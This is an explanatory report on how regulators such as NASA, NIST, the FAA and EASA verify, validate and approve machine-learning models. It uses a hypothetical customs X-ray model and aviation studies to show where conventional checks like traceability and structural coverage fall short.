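# Verification, validation and explainability of machine-learning models in regulated government work: what reviews can and cannot establish

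## How government bodies review software before and during service

Before putting important software into service, a government body such as a space agency or a benefits office usually sets requirements, collects evidence that the software meets them, and has a named official decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That decision comes at a review gate, a planned point at which officials examine the evidence and decide whether the system may proceed. Engineers developed this procedure for programs that people write line by line. Some of the software now under review contains a learned model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than written rules.

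### Verification, validation and risk acceptance

Verification checks that a product meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that the product and the requirements themselves serve the intended use. In the systems engineering rules that bind its projects, NASA (2023) gives the engineers' shorthand for these as "Did I build the product right" and "Am I building the right product", respectively. NASA also treats the validation of requirements as continuous work. Each requirement must be clear, consistent with the others, verifiable on its own, and traceable to a higher goal.

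Software can pass verification and still fail validation. In an invented example, a benefits office orders an online application form, and one written requirement is that the form must refuse any application with an empty surname field. Testers submit blank surnames in every way they can think of, the form refuses them all, and the software passes verification. When the office opens the form to the public, people who have only one name cannot apply for money that the law entitles them to. The software fails validation because the requirement itself was wrong, and more testing against that requirement would not have helped.

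Independent verification and validation (IV&V) means that people outside the project do this checking. Staff whose budget depends on a delivery date have a reason to interpret doubtful results favorably. NASA addresses part of this problem through its Technical Authority, a group of engineers and safety specialists whose funding comes from outside the project and who must agree to how the project settles reviewers' objections. Independence removes one source of bias, but an outside team that runs the developer's tests will miss whatever those tests miss.

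Even good checking leaves some risk, which somebody has to accept. NASA defines acceptable risk as risk that the project, its governing committee and its customers understand and agree to, so that they require no further specific action against it. Under this definition, measurements can help these parties decide whether to accept a risk, but cannot replace their agreement.

### One review cycle at NASA

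NASA, for example, publishes what must be ready before each life-cycle review and what must be true for the project to pass. The technical team, the project manager and the chair of the review agree on the success criteria beforehand. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, reviewers typically get the material a couple of weeks ahead. They file their objections on standard forms, and the review stays open until the parties, including the Technical Authority, agree on what to do about each one. The board then reports to management, and the Decision Authority, the person NASA has empowered to make such decisions, signs a memo recording that the project passed.

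| Review | What goes in | What a pass asserts |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | Requirements ready to be fixed; a first choice of method for verifying each | The requirements answer the stakeholders' needs and reflect the intended use |
| Preliminary design | A preliminary design; the verification and validation plan | The design should meet the requirements at acceptable risk |
| Critical design | A detailed design; updated plans | The design should meet the requirements with adequate margins, and building can start |
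| Test readiness | Approved test plans and procedures; a record of the exact version under test | The tests can reasonably be expected to meet their objectives |
| System acceptance | Verification and validation results; documents that match the system as built | The required tests are complete and indicate that the system will work in its expected environment |
| Operational readiness | Trained operators; written procedures; resolved test failures | The system and its staff are ready, and the testing fitted the expected environment |
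| Flight readiness | Final results; final certification for use | Operations can proceed safely at acceptable risk |

Officials at lower levels accept smaller risks. The project's leadership accepts the residual risk before a test where the rules require it, and the project manager accepts it before operations.

Passing a later review establishes more than passing an earlier one. A pass at either design review is a forecast about a product that does not exist yet, and officials judge the finished product only from system acceptance onward. Early on, a project can pass with undecided items if it has a credible plan and schedule for resolving each one, but it must have resolved them by acceptance. Even a late pass can rest partly on waivers, which are documented permissions not to meet a particular requirement, so a project can pass without meeting every requirement.

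NASA requires projects to fix their verification and validation plan at the preliminary design review, well before there are results to report. It added this rule in the current revision of its requirements; the previous revision required the results but didn't say when the plan was due. Without such a deadline, a project could wait to see how the system behaves and then choose tests it passes.

From acceptance on, the assertions also depend on the "expected environment", and testers can reproduce only the conditions that somebody thought to write down. After launch, NASA revisits this limit in a review that compares the spacecraft's observed performance with the prediction. Where the two differ, engineers must understand the difference well enough to predict future behaviour with confidence.

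NASA holds a life-cycle review when the project has met the entry conditions, rather than on a fixed date. A pass has no general expiry date, unlike a different kind of approval that must be renewed by a set date.

### Security authorisation of US federal systems

Before a US federal agency runs an information system, an official has to authorise it. The procedure comes from *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the White House budget office requires agencies to apply. Agency staff prepare, categorise the system by how much harm a breach could do, choose safeguards (which NIST calls controls), install them, and have assessors test whether they work. The last two steps are authorising the system and monitoring it.

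The authorising official receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and when the agency means to fix them. The official consults the agency's senior risk officer and then decides whether to accept the risk. No other official can accept it in that person's place. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer is the authorising official.

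The official either grants or refuses approval. Approval comes with terms and conditions and, normally, an expiry date. It means the official has judged the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation to be acceptable, on the understanding that some risk remains whatever the agency does. An agency with good enough monitoring may drop the expiry date and move to ongoing authorisation, under which the official reviews the risk at set intervals and can still withdraw approval.

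NIST's monitoring step assumes that systems and their surroundings change constantly. These changes include staff turnover and a new location as well as new software. NIST also warns that changes made by outside suppliers can be hard to detect.

A security authorisation covers security and privacy, and the package does not have to show that the system gives correct answers. A fraud-detection program could hold a valid authorisation even if half the people it flagged were innocent. The agency's own acceptance tests deal with accuracy, as do the federal rules on high-impact AI for some uses. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety.

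### Where a learned model comes from

Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in an online handbook for systems engineers, that the high-level definitions of verification and validation do not change when part of a system is AI. Engineers treat that part as a subsystem and check it and its connections to the rest of the system as they would any other, but the way the AI is developed makes this difficult.

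To prepare training data for a model that finds cars in photographs, people draw a box around each object in a large collection of pictures and record what the box contains, a routine that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. The model begins as a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose starting values mean nothing. A training program adjusts the weights using the labelled pictures, without anyone writing down what a car looks like. The program runs a picture through the formula and compares the output with the label. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the output closer to the label, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − η(∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error and η is a small step size.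 The program repeats this many times over the collection until the error stops falling.

A low error on the training data proves little, since a model with enough weights can more or less memorise the answers. Developers therefore hold back a second labelled collection, the test data, and keep it out of training. The score on the test data is an estimate of how the model will do on new cases that resemble the test cases. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", a third portion of data that they use to choose between candidate models. The name is unfortunate, because choosing between candidates is not validation in the reviewer's sense.)

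According to the National Academies, data specify correct functioning for a learned component, as written requirements do for other software, but this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If the test photographs had come from the same source as the training photographs, the bears in them would probably have stood in snow too, and the system would have scored well by relying on the snow.

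Adding data helps, but Pullum notes that there are no strong guarantees about when a data set is large enough, and that size alone does not suffice. The data must also cover the operational domain, which is the stated range of conditions in which the system is approved to work.

### Learned AI and learning AI

Whether a model's weights keep changing after approval matters a great deal to reviewers. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in the operating environment, from "learning AI", which keeps changing there. The agency chose these terms over the more common "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

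A learned AI in this sense is a model whose parameters do not change once it is in service. The developer can put that version through safety assurance during design, and the FAA can accept it. Operators may keep recording data, and the developer may train new versions on it, but each one must go through assurance again, which limits how often the developer can update the model. The developer must also consider at the start the range of conditions the product will meet over its life. If conditions later fall outside that range, the FAA would handle this through its existing programme for the safety of aircraft in service, as it would for any other equipment.

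This arrangement does not work for AI that keeps learning in service. The system may change while it is operating, so nobody can qualify each version, and the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards that as a research topic and warns that such a system may adapt in ways that make it worse. Frozen models are easier to regulate but still present difficulties. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for them, but it finds the detailed guidance for conventional software inadequate. DO-178C is the main aviation standard for conventional software.

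### A customs model under yearly review

A hypothetical customs agency X-rays shipping containers at a port. Its officers cannot open them all, so a frozen model examines each image and flags the containers they should open. The agency trained the model on images of containers that officers had already opened, so it knew what each one held. Under the written requirement, the model must flag at least 95% of the containers that hold contraband, so its miss rate, the share of those containers it fails to flag, may not exceed 5%. The agency reviews the model once a year.

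At the requirements review, someone should point out that a model that flags every container would meet this requirement and pass verification but be useless, so the agency also needs a limit on unnecessary openings. At test readiness, officials settle which images to test on and record which version of the model they are testing. At acceptance, they see the results, which show a catch rate above 95%. A separate official authorises the system's security after checking whether an intruder could tamper with the images or the model. The responsible official then signs, and the model enters service, with its next review the following year.

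The official signs off on the model based on its score on images of past cargo, taken by particular scanners, with contraband hidden in the ways smugglers favoured at the time. But the approval covers containers that have not arrived yet. What can the official conclude from a passed review, about which conditions, and for how long?

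## Why checks built for conventional software say little about a learned model

The customs official's only evidence about the model was its score on images of past cargo. If people had written the program line by line, engineers could also have read it and shown which line carries out which requirement. Aviation regulators rely heavily on this sort of inspection. DO-178C, their main standard for airborne software, lists the checks separately, so a reviewer can assess how much of each one still applies when the program contains a learned model.

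Before the checks begin, a safety assessment assigns the software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), the developer should satisfy every objective that DO-178C sets for that level and produce the records to show it. DO-178C has 43 verification objectives, and fewer of them apply at the lower levels.

### Tracing requirements and reading code

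Traceability means that engineers can follow every requirement down to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Between the two are "low-level requirements", which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Suppose the customs agency also runs an ordinary program that must flag any container whose weight differs from the declared weight by more than 2%. An engineer can point to the line that makes this comparison. If another line flags everything from one shipper and traces to no requirement, either somebody forgot to write the requirement down or the line shouldn't be there. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, trace records, test results and coverage data together show that every function in the code traces to a requirement.

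Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, applied the standard's objectives to a frozen neural network, the kind of learned model behind most image recognition. Training sets the network's weights automatically, and in practice nobody can say which weight serves which requirement. They conclude that a developer cannot meet the traceability objectives for the model itself. The developer can still trace requirements to data, for instance by recording that certain training images were included because the system must work at night.

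In a code review, a second engineer reads the program and looks for mistakes such as a reversed comparison. This works for the code that runs a network, which is short and readable. But the weights are a very long table of numbers, and a reviewer who finds 0.0137 in row 4,211 cannot tell whether it should be 0.0140.

Carmakers have the same problem with ISO 26262, their safety standard. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, held workshops with Swedish automotive experts and found that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. The paper calls the standard's source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing "not applicable". This is slightly too strong, because engineers can apply both to the code around the weights, though they learn little about the weights that way.

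### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code its tests have run. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then look for code that no test has run. Such code may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the program contains a function nobody intended.

Statement coverage means every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means every decision, such as an "if", has also evaluated to both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest criterion, also requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. DO-178C requires statement coverage from Level C upward, decision coverage from Level B, and MC/DC at Level A.

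Suppose the ordinary customs program opens a container if the weight is wrong and the shipper is new, or if there has been a tip-off. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Wrong weight | New shipper | Tip-off | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight, tests 1 and 3 only in the shipper, and tests 3 and 4 only in the tip-off. The decision changes within each pair. According to the toolmaker LDRA, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey in which many developers considered the criterion difficult and its cost exorbitant.

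For a neural network it is very cheap. A network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, outputs either the sum or zero, whichever is larger. The code is roughly this:

```
for each neuron:
    s = 0
    for each input to the neuron:
        s = s + weight * input
    if s > 0: output s
    else: output 0
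```

Suppose a toy network has two middle neurons and one final neuron, and its input is an image made of two numbers, 1 and 2. The first middle neuron has weights 1 and 1, so its sum is 3 and it outputs 3. The second has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is −1 and it outputs 0. The final neuron also has weights 1 and −1, so it outputs 3 − 0 = 3, which the agency interprets as a strong sign of contraband. Processing this one image runs both loops and exercises both outcomes of the "if", which gives full statement and decision coverage. It also gives full MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

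If we reverse the signs of the four middle weights, the middle neurons output 0 and 1, the last neuron's sum is −1, and the network outputs 0, meaning no contraband. The coverage report is identical, again showing 100%, even though the two networks classify the container differently.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage in 15 networks that did jobs from reading digits to steering cars. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in all 15, and for most of the networks a single input was enough. They counted lines of Python, which is a weaker measure than MC/DC, but a stricter measure would change little because the networks' arithmetic contains so few decisions. Full coverage can still show that testers have exercised the code for loading images or handling errors, but it gives no information about what the network learned.

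### Regression testing

After a change, engineers rerun old tests to check that what used to work still does. With hand-written code, they can use the trace records to find the functions the change could affect and concentrate on those. Retraining a network can change every weight, so engineers cannot rule out an effect on any of its behaviour.

They can still rerun the old test images, but the score may stay the same even if the model's behaviour has changed. Suppose two versions of the customs model each catch 96 of 100 test containers with contraband. The old version misses four with drugs inside furniture, and the new one misses four with drugs under fruit. Both meet the 95% requirement. Comparing the results image by image would reveal all eight differences, but the requirement gives no basis for deciding whether any of them matter.

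Regression testing works much better when the weights stay frozen and only the computer changes, because engineers can then use the old outputs as the expected answers.

### The missing specification

Each of these checks compares a program with a statement of what it should do, and for a task like recognising contraband nobody knows how to write that statement in enough detail. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, a researcher at NASA's Langley centre, calls the missing statement an "actionable specification". Goodloe defines a system as correct if, whenever condition ψ holds when it starts, condition φ holds when it finishes. An actionable φ is precise enough that engineers can also deduce from it which outcomes are wrong.

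For the weight check, ψ is the condition that the program has received two valid weights, and φ is the condition that it has flagged the container exactly when the weights differ by more than 2%. For contraband, φ would have to define which patterns of grey pixels show a pistol, from every angle and behind every kind of cargo. Goodloe gives the example of a bird classifier, whose developers may have many gigabytes of pictures but no specification of a hummingbird.

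The data therefore take the place of the requirement, as the National Academies observed. The Naval Postgraduate School study *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) calls such a specification inductively defined, because developers set it by choosing a data set and a training objective. Kroll and Berzins ask what one can validate or verify against without an explicit specification.

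The customs agency's explicit requirement, the 95% catch rate, sets only how often the model must be right. Somebody has to open a given container to find out whether the model was right about it. The requirement also doesn't specify which 5% the model may miss, so a model that misses every pistol could still pass if pistols make up 3% of the contraband.

Some learned models do have a specification. Goodloe cites ACAS Xu, which warns of possible collisions between aircraft and recommends manoeuvres. Engineers already know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write down what it should do and test a network against that. Engineers can sometimes specify safe behaviour for the surrounding system instead, such as staying inside a permitted area, and have a run-time monitor enforce it. Goodloe advises concentrating on building systems for which actionable specifications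 exist. That is prudent, but he also says that the most compelling uses of machine learning in autonomous systems are in areas such as perception, which lack such specifications.

A missing specification is different from randomness, though the two are easy to confuse, and Goodloe refers to the "probabilistic behavior of machine learning". Training usually involves random numbers, but once the weights are frozen, the network is a fixed formula, and a developer can make it give the same output every time it receives the same image. Testers who then ran one image through it a thousand times would learn nothing about the next container. By contrast, a program that selects 2% of containers at random is unpredictable but has a complete specification, so testers can check that it selects the right proportion and doesn't favour any shipper.

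### Neuron coverage

As code coverage gave no information about the weights, Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. Under their definition, a test set covers a neuron if at least one input pushes the neuron's output above a threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = (neurons with output above *t* for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

The ten inputs that executed all of the code covered only 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network, so neuron coverage does distinguish small test sets from large ones. Coverage also depends on the threshold *t* that the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network whose coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

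Pei and colleagues also used the measure to generate tests. Their program, DeepXplore, alters an input step by step until one of several networks trained for the same job disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate more neurons. If the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input by hand. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left for one picture but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it. The method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share.

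DeepXplore found thousands of errors, but this is weak evidence for neuron coverage because the program also searched directly for disagreements between models. In three trials on images of digits, it found fewer disagreements when coverage was also a goal than when it was not (776 compared with 871 in the first trial), although the altered images were more varied.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage more directly. They modified two standard methods for making small input changes that cause a network to err, so that the changes also raised neuron coverage. With eight networks, they generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. If neuron coverage were a good guide, test sets with higher coverage should have exposed more errors. Coverage and errors exposed had a strong positive correlation in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage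 also tended to make the images less natural.

Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call neuron coverage useless, and their "defects" were all errors caused by small, deliberate changes, so the result may not apply to ordinary mistakes. But other work also casts doubt on coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier successes to the search for adversarial inputs rather than to coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated by a coverage-driven tool, which increased coverage but not the networks' quality.

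Like high neuron coverage, high code coverage doesn't guarantee good tests. Aviation engineers mainly use code coverage to find code that their requirements-based tests have missed. When they find an unexecuted line, they can read it and work out which requirement or test is missing, but inspecting an inactive neuron usually doesn't reveal this.

Researchers have since tried finer measures. Some measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a family of measures modelled on MC/DC. One of them checks whether a change in one neuron's sign can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that calculates six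 such measures.

Others compare the tests with the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes "surprise adequacy", which measures how unlike the training data a test input is. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) identifies the neurons that matter most and uses them to judge a test set by how much its inputs differ in meaning. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) continues the work on neuron and layer coverage. For approvals, aviation regulators have turned to learning assurance, which is planned evidence about data, training and testing.

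### What a developer can still do under DO-178C

Several parts of DO-178C work for a learned model without much change. Dmitriev and colleagues find that a developer can meet the objectives for planning, quality assurance and configuration management at any level. Configuration management keeps track of versions. Without it, an official could not know that the weights in service are the ones that passed the tests.

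They go further for Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, and argue that a developer can meet every objective. In their scheme, the network is trained before software development begins and counts as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. At Level D, developers don't have to verify low-level requirements or measure structural coverage, but they must test the program against high-level requirements, which people can write in ordinary language.

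The argument is reasonable, but it works because Level D reviewers never have to look inside the network, and it also depends on how the developer classifies the weights. DO-178C has a category for files of settings that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, and weights seem to fit it. Even at Level D, though, developers must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they don't put the weights in that category.

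### The runway-sign classifier

The same three researchers then tried the scheme on an example. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, built a prototype that finds the signs beside runways and taxiways. A camera on the aircraft supplies an image, a frozen network marks each sign and says whether it is an instruction or information, and conventional software reads the text. They imagined three uses for the network:

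| Use | What the system does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's aid | Reads the sign aloud to a pilot who can also see it | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew about signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if they do not react | C |
| Autonomous aircraft | Uses the signs to work out its position and steer | B or A |

The requirements included working in normal light and clear visibility, recognising signs less than 75 metres away, and detecting at least 95% of them. The researchers chose the figures arbitrarily. They found no public collection of airport-sign images, so they made 500 of four airports in a flight simulator and took about 50 real frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. They treated the training images as part of the requirements, and colleagues reviewed them for accuracy and consistency. To trace tests to requirements, they sorted the test images into folders named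 after the requirements they tested.

The network scored over 99% on the combined simulated and real test images. They call this figure "precision", but they calculated it as the share of real signs that the network detected, which engineers usually call recall. False alarms don't lower it. (A separate group of tests did include objects with text on them that weren't signs, and there the network was supposed to detect nothing.)

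The 99% figure is probably optimistic for a new airport, because the simulated training and test images came from the same four airports. The network also did worse at first on the simulated test images than on the ones used during development. The researchers studied the failures and found errors in the labels and too few training images for some conditions. They fixed these problems and tested again until the network passed. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the test images had influenced the model.

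The researchers conclude that their approach can meet all the Level D objectives for the pilot's aid. They tested only on a PC and left out putting the network on aircraft hardware because they expected conventional methods to cover it. The other two uses have the same network and test results, but those results are not enough for approval because a failure would do more harm. For Levels A to C, the researchers list measures they were still evaluating, such as using two dissimilar networks or detecting unusual neuron activity in flight. The list also includes neuron coverage, which they acknowledge needs further analysis.

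### From trained model to embedded code

Moving a network to an aircraft computer can change its outputs. Developers train it on large machines with special software, and the aircraft computer may store numbers with fewer digits or add them in a different order. Order matters because the computer rounds after each addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

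In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose a way to decide how much the embedded version of a model may differ from the trained model. They require the embedded version to pass every accuracy check that the trained model passed. Developers could instead demand outputs that are identical down to the last bit, but the researchers consider this a very hard constraint.

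Let *f* be the correct answers, *f*₁ the trained model and *f*₂ the embedded version. Let *M* be a measure of error and *R* the largest value that the designers allow. The engineers look for a safety margin *g* and a maximum difference ε such that:

if *M*(*f*, *f*₁) ≤ *R* − *g* and |*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)| ≤ ε for every input *x* in the data set, then *M*(*f*, *f*₂) ≤ *R*.

For the average absolute error, *g* equals ε. One test case was a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so the embedded version could differ from the trained model by up to 0.017. The calculation was repeated for eight measures, and the strictest allowed a difference of only 0.008.

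On an embedded processor with ordinary 32-bit numbers, the largest difference over 4,288 test samples was 0.0000007, far below the limit. In server simulations of coarser formats, the weight estimator passed with 14-bit integers but failed with 12-bit ones, while a second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, failed at 14 bits. Engineers therefore can't assume that a number format safe for one model is safe for another.

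At this stage engineers again have a specification they can check, which is that the embedded program must give the same outputs as the trained model to within ε. They can check this without knowing the correct answers, and conventional methods become useful, but the tools are less mature. The authors had to modify the exported model files before the code generators would accept them. None of the open-source generators they considered could handle one component of the weight estimator, so they rebuilt the estimator by hand in another design tool.

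They also measured the differences only on test inputs, so 0.0000007 is the largest difference they saw, not a proven maximum. They suggest that future work could supply a proof. When they wrote, the industry standard for learned models, ED-324, was still a draft. Both the draft and the European regulator's guidance covered only less critical failures, those with "major" or "minor" effects.

An accurate copy of a trained model reproduces the model's mistakes. The weight estimator's largest error on the test data was 0.55, within the designers' limit of 1.0. Moving the estimator to the embedded processor changed its outputs by less than a millionth, so its errors on that data stayed almost the same.

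## What process evidence and assurance cases contribute

The weight estimator's accuracy depended on what its developers did before they moved it to the embedded processor, including where they got the data, who checked that data, and how they chose among the models they trained. Aviation regulators examine this earlier work through learning assurance.

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on AI (March 2024) defines learning assurance as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The model must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (do well on data it did not see in training) and be robust (cope with disturbed or unusual inputs). EASA also sets requirements for explaining a model's outputs.

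### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the code, and the right arm runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, published a W-shaped version, which adds a second V for data and training. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers the steps that the first project left open, mainly those that take a trained model onto its final computer.

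For the customs model, a reviewer might receive these records:

| Step | Record | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The catch rate, the limit on unnecessary openings, and a description of the operational domain | The model's requirements follow from what the customs agency needs |
| Data management | Image sources, labelling instructions, and the split into training, validation and test data | The images suit the operational domain and the labels are right |
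| Preparation for training | A plan with the error measures, the candidate designs and the rule for choosing between them | The team settled these choices before training |
| Training | Training logs and the frozen weights | This model came from these data under this plan |
| Verification of training | A test report and a list of failures | The model does well enough on images it has not seen |
| Implementation | A description of every change needed to run the model on the port's computer | Nobody changed the model without recording it |
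| Verification on the target hardware | Measurements of speed, memory use and accuracy | The installed program still performs as required |
| Independent check of data and learning | A report that follows the data through the whole project | The team used the data correctly, and the data match the requirements |

Ordinary tests of the complete system then close the process.

These records let reviewers trace a model back to its data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA wants developers to document every step from raw data to the delivered model, so that auditors can look for the cause when the model behaves oddly. If the customs model starts flagging every container from one shipper, an auditor could check the training images and might find that all of that shipper's containers in them held drugs.

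The records also help a reviewer interpret a test score. Suppose one team trains a model, tests it once and reports a catch rate of 96%. Another team trains twenty models, runs them all on the test images and submits the best one, which also scores 96%. The second score is probably too high, because the best of the twenty is likely to have been partly lucky with those particular images. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart only from the records. Cima and colleagues correct the 2020 report, whose wording could suggest that developers may use the test data while they are still choosing a model. They allow developers to test several models on the same test data only under careful control.

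### Writing down the operational domain

EASA asks for descriptions of the operational domain, which covers the whole system, and the "operational design domain", which covers the component that contains the model, together with the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. For the customs agency, the operational domain would include the port, its opening hours, the kinds of cargo and the officers who act on the flags. The operational design domain would list conditions that affect the images, such as scanner type, resolution, lorry speed and cargo density.

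Getting from one description to the other is hard, and EASA gives only limited guidance on it, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). An official may write that the system must work in all weather, but someone then has to work out how rain affects an X-ray image, how much of that effect the model should tolerate, and which test images would show that it does.

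Reviewers can compare the data with the domain. The data are complete if they cover the whole domain, and representative if they contain its conditions in roughly the proportions that will occur in service.

Suppose the port has two scanners, A and B, and receives dry and refrigerated containers. The test data contain 600 images of dry containers and 200 of refrigerated containers from scanner A, and 200 of dry containers from scanner B. Both scanners and both container types appear in the data, but no image shows a refrigerated container from scanner B, so the data are incomplete. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 3¹⁰ (59,049) combinations, and no agency will collect enough images of each.

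Complete test data can still give the wrong answer if the mix of cases differs from the mix at the port. Suppose the model catches 99% of the contraband in refrigerated containers and 94.5% in dry ones. If refrigerated containers make up 20% of the contraband cases in the test data, the overall catch rate is 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 94.5% = 95.4%, and the model passes. If they make up only 5% of the contraband cases at the port, the catch rate there is 94.7%, and the model misses its target.

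Both comparisons work only for conditions on the list. The bear detector's developers might have listed season, time of day and distance from the camera without thinking to check whether the dogs in their photographs stood in snow as often as the bears did.

### What MLEAP tried

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find methods that developers could use for these steps. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. The team, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, used three aviation tasks. The first is transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong. The second is finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, where a network has to reproduce existing tables of advice.

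The team reviewed more than 80 sources on data quality and identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It then tested methods on small practice data sets, moved the promising ones to larger sets, and applied them to the aviation tasks. Ideally, each method would measure one factor at a time, but none could isolate even a subset of the factors. Most were originally designed for other purposes, and experts had to interpret the results. The methods gave some useful information about tables and images, but the experiments on speech did not help.

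Belkacem and colleagues still call the results encouraging, and they dismiss few of the methods. They recommend combining several. They also recommend that developers use the design domain to decide which data to collect, then study the trained model's errors to find out what the data lack. This is sensible, although each round of repairs makes the data that revealed the errors less independent, as happened with the runway-sign classifier.

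The project also studied generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training data. In a simple textbook version, training picks one model out of *N* possible ones using *n* examples. Then, except with probability δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

A tiny network with 100 weights of 8 bits each has *N* = 2⁸⁰⁰. With 100,000 training images and δ = 5%, its true error is at most 5.3 percentage points above its training error, which is a useful bound. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, the same formula gives a bound of about 1,050 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

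Newer methods measure a model's complexity more finely, but Belkacem and colleagues found a similar limit. Their bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also note that some measures used in such bounds get worse as generalisation improves. This matters because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, one of EASA's objectives calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. EASA concedes that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives.

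Even a tight bound would not answer the customs official's question. The formula assumes that the training images are independent draws from the same mix of containers that will arrive later, but representativeness is one of the properties that the project's data methods could not measure directly.

### The rules in October 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. These cover systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

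Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. The proposal had not appeared by 10 September.

EASA is expanding its concept paper ahead of the rules. It published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and advanced automation, where the human user may not be present.

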